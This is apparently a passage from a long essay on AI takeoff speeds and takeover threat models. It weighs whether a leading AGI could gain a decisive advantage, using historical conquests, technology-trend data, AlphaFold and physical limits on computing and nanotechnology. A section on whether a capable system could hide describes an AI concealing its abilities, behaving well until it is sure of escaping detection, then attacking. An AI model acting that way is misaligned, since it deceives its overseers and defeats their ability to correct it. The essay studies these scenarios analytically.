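The tenfold speed-up from the idle chips ends once the system is using them all, because further steps then require new chips or better ideas. If weaker AI is already using them, an AGI may be able to displace it and use the chips more productively, but its owner must first buy them or take them over. In the last case, the AGI makes progress faster than at the start even though each step is four times as hard. The returns parameter r measures this same balance between effort and difficulty for AI software.

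Several people questioned whether the equation's two quantities behave as Bostrom supposed. Brundage reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a relationship between a technology's funding and how fast it improves. If ten times the effort doesn't produce ten times the progress, the last row of the table is too optimistic. However, funding is a rough measure of effort, and people may spend most where progress is hardest, which would hide any effect. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may also face. He thought this might explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent. But their example shows only that a large brain isn't enough for superintelligence. Yudkowsky would agree, since he attributed most of the difference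 between people and chimpanzees to algorithms.

Hanson replied to Bostrom that there is "no one place" to improve intelligence, because intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules. On this view, recalcitrance is the combined difficulty of thousands of separate jobs, with no shortcut for a small project. A learning method that improves many skills at once would be such a shortcut. AlphaZero's method did this for three board games, but those are a very small sample of mental tasks.

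Bostrom compared how long takeoff lasts with how many months or years separate the projects to judge whether the leading project would win. He called takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Countries have often reached the same military technology years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States did. If AI projects were that far apart and takeoff lasted a few days, the leader would finish before the next project began takeoff, and Bostrom thought it would then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would go through it at the same time.

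### How large a lead is enough

The United States did not dominate the world with its monopoly on atomic bombs. It had only a handful of bombs in the first two years, and its leaders didn't try to conquer the rest of the world before the Soviet Union built its own. So even sole possession of a powerful weapon may not bring dominance if the holder can't produce it quickly or doesn't want to use it.

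Kokotajlo based his 2019 figure of a 30-year lead on a comparison of countries using the Elo system, which rates chess players. In that system, a 400-point advantage means roughly a 90 per cent chance of winning, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had such an advantage over the entire world of 1910. But Hanson's point about autarky applies here too. Germany in 1939 imported most of its oil, and in the world of 1910 it would have had to win before its fuel and spare parts ran out, or quickly seize and rebuild the industries that supplied them.

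Kokotajlo examined three real conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 with at most a few thousand men, which gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo argued that the conquerors' technology was better than their opponents' but not enormously so, that they knew little about the places they invaded, and that they often fought among themselves. Because they succeeded anyway, he thought an AI with a tiny share of the world's resources might too.

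Readers objected that the conquests succeeded in large part because of disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven Cortés out and before he returned to besiege it, and killed the new emperor and a great many others. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor, and Pizarro arrived just as two of that emperor's sons were finishing a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo partly accepted the objection, adding that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

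Local allies mattered at least as much. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, so his 500 men with better weapons did not defeat the empire by themselves. Allies weaken the comparison less than disease does, because Cortés won them partly through diplomacy, and an AGI could recruit people too.

Afonso is the most useful of the three cases, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries and many of them had guns. His main advantage was his ships and naval artillery. He used them to take several ports, with some local help at Goa, but he gained no large territory inland and failed to take Aden in 1513. A modest technological lead can evidently be enough to control a chokepoint but not to rule everyone who depends on it.

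Kokotajlo also chose all three men knowing that they had succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons, and only four of the men survived. To estimate how likely a small group with better technology is to win, one would also have to count failed expeditions like his.

### How time becomes technology, and how rivals get it back

The faster technology advances, the larger the technological lead that a given head start provides. If a rival reaches every invention six months after the leader, it is half a year of progress behind at the old pace, the equivalent of five years behind if progress is ten times as fast, and 50 years behind if it is a hundred times as fast. This is why Yudkowsky could treat a one-day lead as serious. But the gap grows this way only if the delay stays at six months as progress speeds up, which depends on what causes the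 delay.

If the rival is behind because it still has research to do, faster research will shorten the delay, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars and the wind. If it is behind because it has to build a factory, or because secrets take a fixed time to leak, the delay may hardly change, in which case faster progress widens the technological gap.

Hanson had asked how one project could possibly innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered in 2019 with a simple model in which a project can lead without doing so. In the model, each project can use all public inventions plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets leads, even if the others together invent far more.

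Adding leaks to this model shows how large such a lead could get. If every secret comes out after the same delay, and nobody discovers it independently before then, the lead settles at

lead = secret progress per year × years until a secret leaks

Suppose public inventions advance everyone's technology by 10 years in each calendar year, and the leader's secret inventions add one more year to its own. If secrets last 18 months, its lead levels off at 1.5 years of progress, which is enough to win contracts but probably not wars. If the leader could secretly add 10 years of progress annually, as much as all public inventions combined, its lead would be 15 years. So Kokotajlo is right that a project can get ahead without outdoing everyone else combined, but Hanson's question still applies if the lead has to be very large. The only other way to get a 15-year lead in this example is to keep each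 secret for 15 calendar years, which seems very hard when rivals are also progressing so quickly.

Even a much less advanced side can imitate its opponent quickly. Within about five years of Pizarro's arrival, Inca forces in revolt were using captured horses and Spanish weapons, although too late to drive the Spaniards out. With AI, a single theft could transfer far more, because anyone who copies an AGI's files gets nearly everything its developers have put into the software and then needs only the chips to run it. Smaller leaks come from employees who change jobs, published papers, and products that rivals can buy and study.

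Trade has a similar effect, because a company that sells its best technology also helps its customers to advance. Hanson listed interdependence, leaks and shared standards among the things that bring competitors closer together. When our form of life arose, it seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results among competitors, and he believed this was mainly because information leaked more easily. A leader could keep everything to itself, but it would have to pay for its chips and electricity without the income from selling its best work.

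## The claim that weaker AI would make the inventions first, 2018–2025

Hanson based his case on how economies work, and he expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this has made Hanson's position less relevant, and Paul Christiano has replaced him as the main defender of gradual progress. Christiano says much more than Hanson about the AI systems that would come just before an AGI.

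In his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of AGI would be easier to build than AGI itself and would change the world almost as much. He concluded that very powerful AI would come first and would already have transformed the world by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. He expected AI to push economic growth to about 50 per cent a year before it reached 100 per cent, probably with years between the two.

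### A test based on world output

Christiano also proposed a test of his view. If he is right, world output will double over some four-year period before it begins its first one-year doubling. The world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year and so doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four would take growth of 19 per cent a year, more than any large country has ever sustained. The "slow takeoff" he predicts is therefore slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expects.

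AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists only two apparent cases. One falls between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, which is less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. Nobody really knows how much people produced in those periods. In every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, the slower doubling came first. Christiano has explained that he set the threshold roughly where a takeoff would be faster than anything in history. He still gave such a takeoff about a 30 per cent chance, and the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines 10 to 20 per cent.

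The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out a flaw in this test, which is that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms it. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts out tiny and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. Total output then rises by 118 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI-driven part grows tenfold every year instead, output rises by only 26 per cent in those four years, and the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI's growth rate is constant in both cases.

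The test also measures the whole world's output, not who controls the technology behind it. If one company's AI produced most of the growth that doubled the economy in four years, Christiano would have predicted growth correctly, but that company might still dominate everyone else.

### How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

An AGI could still surprise everyone if its abilities arrived in a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looks for such jumps in 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. It measures each jump by how many years early it came, given the earlier rate of progress. For example, a technology that stood at 600 units and had been gaining two a year would be expected to reach 800 in 100 years. If it got there in five, it arrived 95 years early.

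They found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend. The table gives five of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,000 | Took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years |
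| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | About 230 | Shelled Paris from 75 miles away, with poor accuracy |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | No clear saving on the cost of an explosion |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Cut the time from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes |

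Several of these jumps gave nobody much power. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace could tell in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good idea. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while other trends averaged 0.7. This mildly supports Christiano's view, because the ability to do research is closer to overall performance than to a single feature.

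About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century, but the researchers had picked trends where they expected to find jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, estimated that about four had a jump that large and clear, though that number may be too high. Grace, however, calculated that such jumps made up about 14 per cent of all the progress in her group's trends, and concluded that they were more common than she had thought.

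Some jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the speed record for the crossing jumped by centuries of progress at the old rate. An AI might similarly get steadily better at planning, chemistry and persuasion, but become able to act without human help only when it is good enough at all of these. But anyone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the 1919 record coming, and their owners were already using them for other things.

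The few AI trends in the collection were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs never jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Go better supports the view that AI progress can jump. Christiano himself estimated that DeepMind's best Go program arrived about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind, and he expected jumps to become rarer as a technology turns into an industry with many competitors.

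The atomic bomb is the main exception to that pattern, since the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion on it. Christiano treated the bomb as the most extreme case that seemed plausible for AI. Yudkowsky thought AGI would be more extreme still, so the shortage of precedents didn't trouble him.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that developers could run a huge number of copies as soon as they had built the first. The researchers compare this with a new audio player, which can also spread to millions of computers at once but only replaces a slightly worse player on each. Copying enlarges an existing jump, and does little if the previous program was nearly as good. The researchers find none of the arguments for a jump convincing, but consider the question open.

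### AI as many separate services

Christiano's argument would work whether the earlier AI was one system or thousands. Drexler thought it would be thousands. In his EA Global talk, he gave the example of a translation program that understands history, chemistry and human motives better than any person, because this knowledge improves its translations. It takes in text and produces text, and has no plans of its own. Other services, such as driving a car, require a system that pursues goals, but only within a limited task.

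The most important service here is developing new services. Developers use each advance in AI to build the next, but the improvements add to a stock of techniques rather than to one machine that rewrites itself. Drexler pointed out that AI systems in 2018 could already design certain neural networks better than human experts, and that this hadn't revolutionised the world.

A member of the audience asked whether a system that could learn anything and do anything would be more competitive. Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, since organic chemistry, ancient Greek and playing tennis share no single measure of success. Developers have since found something quite close to such a measure by training models to predict text on every subject, which teaches them chemistry and Greek but not how to play tennis. So a few general models now provide many of the services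 that Drexler expected to come from separate systems. But companies rent these models out by the task, much as he described.

The world Drexler describes is better protected against a single rogue machine than against a single company. A developer could sell translation to everyone but keep its best system for AI research to itself, leaving its rivals without the one service that produces all the others. Drexler was aware of a similar problem. When asked whether the large technology companies could be trusted to align their AI, he said he worried more about what the people in charge would use it for.

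### The 2022 argument in steps

Christiano applied his general view to nanotechnology in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Three of his points make up a single argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers keep training AI systems to do impressive things, and this weeds out systems that hold back.
2. AI systems get better at improving AI only gradually, so no system suddenly leaps ahead of the one before it.
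3. So before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, others will have done something slightly less impressive in full view of their developers.
4. Systems at that slightly lower level can already either transform human research or kill people by simpler methods.
5. So by the time an AI could overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier AI will have done one of these things.

The fourth step most needs further argument, but Christiano warned that he was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them. He did explain that he expected AI to be useful early because systems that suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes should appear well before systems that can double the pace of AI research. By the time AI can double that pace, he thought, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He also thought well-behaved AI would use up the "free energy",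 such as idle chips or obvious security holes, that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

None of this makes AI safe, because the earlier AI in the fifth step may itself kill people. Christiano still expects wildly superhuman AI and sees no strong technical obstacles around the human level. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He sees very little chance that people would keep control of their future if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running in a server farm. He estimates that less than a year separates a world where AI only does research from one where AI controls armed robots everywhere. His view therefore allows for an abrupt takeover, but in a world already full of advanced AI and probably robots, with research moving very fast.

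The argument also depends on how much time passes between the earlier systems and the later one. Suppose AI first doubles the speed of research only six months before another AI can design nanotechnology. The earlier AI would give the world an extra six months' worth of ideas, but a factory that takes two years to build would be only a quarter finished. With five years between the two, the world could build the factory and several improved versions of it. Christiano himself saw a real chance that the world would become unrecognisable within months of AI's first large impact, in which case much less of the preparation he describes would be in place.

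### Why earlier AI might change very little

Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* almost paragraph by paragraph in September 2021, then debated it with Christiano in writing. He accepted that a slightly weaker AI would always come first, but argued that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology might not have even 10 per cent of the effect. He said that chimpanzees have most of what it takes to make a human brain but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no currency before Bitcoin had both contained nearly all the ideas behind it and handled a tenth as many transactions.

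Christiano thought chimpanzees were the best example for Yudkowsky's side but still a weak one. He argued that evolution selected them for surviving and breeding, which requires very little scientific ability, whereas developers will make each AI as useful as they can. The AI that comes just before AGI should therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI *might* develop more smoothly than human intelligence did, without showing that it will, and that human evolution is our only example of general intelligence appearing. His logic is right, but the evidence since then has mostly supported Christiano. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that couldn't have held down most jobs when they came out, so AI can evidently be useful before it matches people at everything.

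Yudkowsky's other main argument was that faster invention makes little difference when institutions limit deployment. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes on trials, approvals and production, so designing one in an hour would save almost nothing. AI that helps to build houses makes no difference if planning rules forbid them. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass human institutions. He thought output would most likely grow by about 5 per cent a year until everybody died, and the four-year doubling would never happen.

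This is a serious problem for a test based on world output. It is less of a problem for the claim that earlier AI would transform research, since a company needs no planning permission to let AI write its software or run its simulations. Several years of better research could barely change output and still give other laboratories tools close to the AGI's. Slow deployment does favour an attacker in one way, though, because a vaccine maker has to run trials to show that the vaccine is safe, and a weapon maker can skip them.

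Christiano also argued that somebody would build a weaker AI first because it would be so profitable. If some sum of money would train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half as much would have trained one that could radically transform it, and its owner would have made absurd profits in between. Yudkowsky could imagine a company making good money from a superhuman translator for those six months, but he didn't see how that would save anyone.

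The underlying disagreement was about how much time "before" implies. Christiano had written that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought this might mean a month before, or an hour. He again used the example of a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently depending on whether each generation of neutrons is 0.999 or 1.001 times the size of the last.

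The comparison with a reactor is weaker than it looks. A reactor changes abruptly only because it goes through about ten generations a second. In the simple model of AI software from earlier, where the returns parameter r decides whether progress speeds up, nothing dramatic happens as r passes 1. If r is 0.99, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.7 per cent longer than the one before, and if r is 1.01, it takes 0.7 per cent less time. When doublings take months, nobody could tell the difference for years. A sudden change would require r to jump well above 1 or each round of improvement to be very short.

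### Whether a capable system could hide

Earlier systems can't help the rest of the world if nobody knows what they can do. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to conceal 95 per cent of its activity would behave itself because it would expect to be caught, while one certain of concealing everything might attack. An AI's skill at hiding could improve smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly, and until then its operators would see only a well-behaved AI.

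Christiano relies on training to eliminate any system that holds back its abilities. This seems right for anything that developers ask for and can score, which includes most valuable research. It is weaker for abilities that no one tests. Training can strengthen only what a model at least sometimes does, so if a model never seriously tries to design a weapon, there is nothing to reward. It would be harder for a model to hide its general skill at chemistry than to hide a particular dangerous use of that skill, or its intention to use it that way.

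The argument about training also doesn't account for secrecy by the developers. Yudkowsky suggested that a company whose AI could design fairly good but not decisive nanotechnology might keep quiet about it, because a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention. He also expected prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale. Only the developers would then have seen the slightly weaker systems.

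### A new kind of AI that nobody takes seriously

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like a brain, has a different reason for expecting little warning. He thinks language models are not an early form of AGI. In his view, the important ability is working out how to do something new, rather than already knowing how to do many things, and continuing to build on each discovery without going wrong. He expects this to require a new kind of AI. In 2025 he guessed that this new kind would need only about 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent.

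Thirty person-years is very little work, since ten researchers could do it in three years, and 300 could do it in about five weeks if they divided it perfectly. Weaker AI that was good at research could shorten this further, because a company could put thousands of AI systems to work on the new method as soon as it showed promise. So if Byrnes is right, earlier progress speeds up the final step, although it may also help rivals copy it.

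He argues partly that a new method has to compete with language models that already do a great deal, so it may look useless until it overtakes them, and by then it has little further to go. That is plausible for a method that learns in a very different way. But the low figure also requires the main idea to be simple and the engineering to be easy, and modern AI has taken a vast amount of engineering. AI Impacts considered a similar argument, that intelligence might come down to one simple algorithm, and replied that people have invented many simple things before, but large jumps have been rare.

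Byrnes and Christiano had already disagreed in 2023 about whether the success of language models counts against a sudden takeoff. Christiano estimated that general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion that year. He assumed that, on the fast-takeoff view, the takeoff would begin when AI's yearly revenue was somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue had already passed two of the six steps without a takeoff, which ruled out outcomes given a third of the probability. On these assumptions, the odds shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of 3 once revenue reaches $100 billion.

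Byrnes objected that his theory doesn't predict the revenue of systems that aren't AGI, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast tritium decays. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so few people would have bet on AI earning less than a billion. He has a point that the early steps were easy to foresee. But Christiano answered that anyone who expects AGI to arrive in a largely unchanged world *is* predicting that other AI won't change it first. That prediction gets harder to defend as revenue grows. OpenAI's revenue alone passed $10 billion a year in 2025, though this is still a tiny share of a world economy of more than $100 trillion.

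### Protein folding as a test case

In one case, weaker AI did make the invention first. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario began with a superhuman AI that solves protein folding, and DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the best-known part of that problem in 2020. It did so in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and for many single-chain proteins its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or plan an experiment, so it isn't an AGI.

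Christiano's side was therefore right about the order of events for this step, but the progress was not especially gradual. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score had stayed at about 40 or below for a decade. It rose to nearly 60 in 2018, with the first version of AlphaFold, and to 87 in 2020, with the second. The first version was the earlier, slightly worse system that Christiano would expect. But Yudkowsky pointed out that only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, and that neither had yet had much effect outside the laboratory.

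AlphaFold also left most of the 2008 scenario undone. It predicts the shape of a known sequence, whereas the AI in the scenario has to find a sequence that will do a given job. A molecular machine also has moving parts, and AlphaFold's usual output is a single still structure. The 2020 version was not built to predict how several different chains fit together, or how proteins bind to other molecules. It also relied heavily on comparisons with related natural proteins, which an entirely new design may not have. Even if all of that were solved, somebody would still have to get from proteins to machines that build with other materials, which is the step that chemists have disputed.

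Almost everyone gained access to the tool. DeepMind published the code in 2021, and by 2022 it had put predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. An academic group led by David Baker at the University of Washington worked without the code, from DeepMind's outline of the method, and built a somewhat less accurate program, RoseTTAFold, within about eight months of the contest. So DeepMind's lead would have been short even if it had published nothing more.

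A future AGI and its rivals will all have AlphaFold, so it doesn't by itself change the gap between them. But nobody can now surprise the rivals by solving protein folding first, and they can use the same predictions to design vaccines and drugs, though AlphaFold doesn't make them any safer from a machine that isn't made of proteins.

DeepMind shared the next version, AlphaFold 3, less freely. This version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules. It came out in May 2024 without its code, and outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. Scientists protested, and six months after the launch DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use only. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, had been using the system all along.

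## How much is left to invent and how hard it is, 2020–2025

AlphaFold is one invention that an AGI might otherwise have made first. How much that matters depends on how many inventions are left and how quickly anyone can make them. The physical limit on how far a technology can improve is separate from the amount of research needed to get there. Engineers may soon finish improving one technology, while another could get a thousand times better but only after decades of work on each step.

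### The least energy a computation can use

The clearest physical limits are in computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after somebody erases it, it has only one. Because the basic laws of physics are reversible, that difference can't simply vanish. It has to move into the surroundings as heat, and the least possible amount is

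E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, uses 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If an operation has to erase only its two inputs, 32 bits in all, Landauer's minimum is 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about eight million times less than the H100 uses.

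No conventional chip could get anywhere near that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far such chips can still improve by adding up the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them. A transistor needs between 10 and 350 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably, and even a simple 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Each of these has to charge at least one wire, which takes more energy the longer the wire is and the higher the voltage. The paper gives every quantity a range and calculates the limit many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. It finds an even chance that improvement will stop before chips are 207 times as efficient as the H100, but the uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way running from about 40 to about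 1,000.

| | Joules per 16-bit operation | Improvement on the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | None |
| Estimated limit for conventional chips | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 200 times |
| Landauer's minimum for erasing 32 bits | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | About 8 million times |

A 207-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings. The efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling every 2.7 years, so at that pace they would reach the limit in about 21 years, or in about two if AI made progress ten times as fast. Nvidia has since sold more efficient chips, so part of this improvement has already happened. Seven to eight doublings is a lot more than the three Vinding allowed for engines and power plants, but it isn't much for a machine that is supposed to keep improving itself.

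Chips still account for most of the cost of computing, though. Ho and colleagues point out that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free, computing would get 11 times cheaper. If they also became 207 times as energy-efficient, it would get about 2,300 times cheaper at the same electricity price. At the present rate of improvement, about 1.5 times a year, reaching that point would also take about 19 years. These estimates cover only hardware and set no limit on how much software could improve.

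### Whether brains are already near the limit

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the human brain uses about a million times as much energy as physics requires. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, put the gap at roughly a factor of ten. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware as efficient as the brain could still be improved about a millionfold, and an AGI might make that improvement quickly. If Cannell is right, most of the possible improvement will have happened by the time hardware matches the brain's efficiency.

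Cannell bases his estimate on synapses, the connections between neurons, treating each as a small device that multiplies a signal by a stored number with up to about 8 bits of precision. Doing this with electric charge takes around 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer, random noise would swamp the result. All the brain's synapses together would then need between 0.1 and 1 watt, and sending signals along the brain's wiring would take about as much again. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which leaves room for a 5- to 50-fold improvement. He also thought that the graphics chips of 2021 were within 10 to 100 times of their limit, not far below the later figure of 207.

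Cannell thinks cells are efficient too. He estimates they spend about one molecule of ATP, their fuel, on each bit of DNA they copy, which is only about 30 times Landauer's minimum.

Two physicists had already doubted that the brain is so close to the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected that sending a bit along a nerve fibre uses far more energy than necessary, although he knew of other very efficient biological processes. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

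A forum reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, explained where Cannell's calculation makes assumptions that thermodynamics doesn't require. A reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold it in place, but a machine can in principle recover nearly all of that energy afterwards. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with noisy electric charges, since a digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers while erasing at most 16 bits. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

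Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and conceded in the comments that he should always specify this. That settles most of the argument about physics. Brains are nowhere near the limit for machines in general, though they may well be close to the limit for machines that work as brains do. The remaining disagreement is about how soon anybody, including an AGI, could build machines that work differently.

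Even among conventional machines, energy efficiency limits an AGI less than it might seem to. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds, which fly far on few calories but can't cross the Atlantic as fast as an aeroplane burning cheap fuel. By Cannell's own estimate, a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand brain-sized minds, using about a kilowatt per mind. That is 100 times the power a brain uses, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each mind's electricity would cost less than $900 a year.

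His argument about speed is stronger. One chip can do arithmetic about as fast as a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs. A developer therefore has to spread the network over a thousand chips, which can run a thousand copies at human speed but can't run one copy a thousand times faster. If this is right, an AGI would have many more workers than its human competitors rather than one extraordinarily fast thinker. But language models already write much faster than people do, so the limit can't be as strict for every useful kind of AI. A chip can also take millions of steps in sequence in the time a neuron takes to fire once, which allows methods that evolution could never have used in a brain.

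### Computers that do not erase information

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid it. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the information about which pair it was is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its outputs to recover its inputs. A reversible computer does a calculation with such gates, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

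The circuits also have to work differently. When a wire in a conventional chip changes from 1 to 0, the charge drains away and its energy turns into heat. A reversible chip would raise and lower the voltage gradually, recovering most of the energy and reusing it in the next step. The more slowly it did this, the less energy it would lose, and physicists know of no lower limit on the loss.

But the slower the circuits are, the more of them a designer needs to do the same work. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* summarises his other reasons for doubt. A reversible computer has to keep all its intermediate results, which takes space, and it is sensitive to noise. A conventional chip cleans up its signals at every step by dissipating energy. In a reversible chip, small errors build up until something corrects them, which also uses energy.

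Cannell said in 2023 that reversible computing was more or less the work of one researcher, Michael Frank, and some students. Frank has since joined a start-up that hopes to sell reversible chips. An AGI could plausibly gain a real hardware advantage in this field, because it has few researchers and much room for improvement, and progress on conventional chips does little to reduce that room. People could also have weaker AI work on it first.

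### What biology proves about small machines

For materials and small machines, the case that much is left to invent goes back to Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). The book uses known physics to work out what people could build with tools that don't exist yet, an approach called exploratory engineering. Drexler assumed that machines could press molecules together at exact positions, a process called mechanosynthesis, instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. One of his designs is a set of gears with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as a haemoglobin molecule has.

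In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) stress that Drexler meant his estimates to be cautious. His computer used sliding diamond rods because they were easy to analyse, not because they were the best choice. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a reversible design that would release 10,000 times less heat per operation, though they made less cautious assumptions.

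Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with algae, which show that tiny, programmable, self-copying factories are possible. An alga is a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, runs on sunlight and copies itself in less than a day. Its ribosomes are molecular machines that read genetic instructions and build whatever protein the instructions specify. Proteins can then make other materials, such as bone and wood.

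Next they argue that living things are far from the best such machines that physics allows, because evolution could search only a small part of the possible designs. It works by small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful by themselves. If an improvement needs five genes at once and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination. Evolution also had no way to start a design again. In giraffes, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, about 15 feet in total, because it follows a route that was direct in fish.

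They explain the softness of flesh in the same way. The forces that fold a protein into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between the atoms in diamond. A molecule held together this loosely often still works after a random change, so evolution can keep adjusting it. Engineers don't need materials that tolerate random changes, so they could use stronger ones.

As an example, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire container a thousandth of a millimetre wide that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real blood cells. They admit that this exact design might well fail, but reply that somebody needs only one design that works.

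This is a good explanation of why the absence of diamond machines in nature is little evidence that they are impossible. It gives much less reason to think that such a machine could copy itself. Aeroplanes carry far more than birds and fly much faster, but no aeroplane finds its own fuel or builds another aeroplane. A self-copying machine has to do everything at once, often with whatever it can find nearby. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a microscopic machine can't keep one part of itself much hotter than the rest, so it can't melt and shape materials as a factory does. Cannell's point about DNA suggests that such machines couldn't copy information using much less energy than cells do, at least by conventional means. But that wouldn't limit how strong they could be or what poisons they could carry.

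As in 2008, Yudkowsky relies on Freitas to estimate how fast such machines could spread, this time citing a calculation that they could black out the sky in less than three days. He and Soares conclude that an AI with a lead of only a few months could use this technology to destroy all its competitors.

### What people have managed to build

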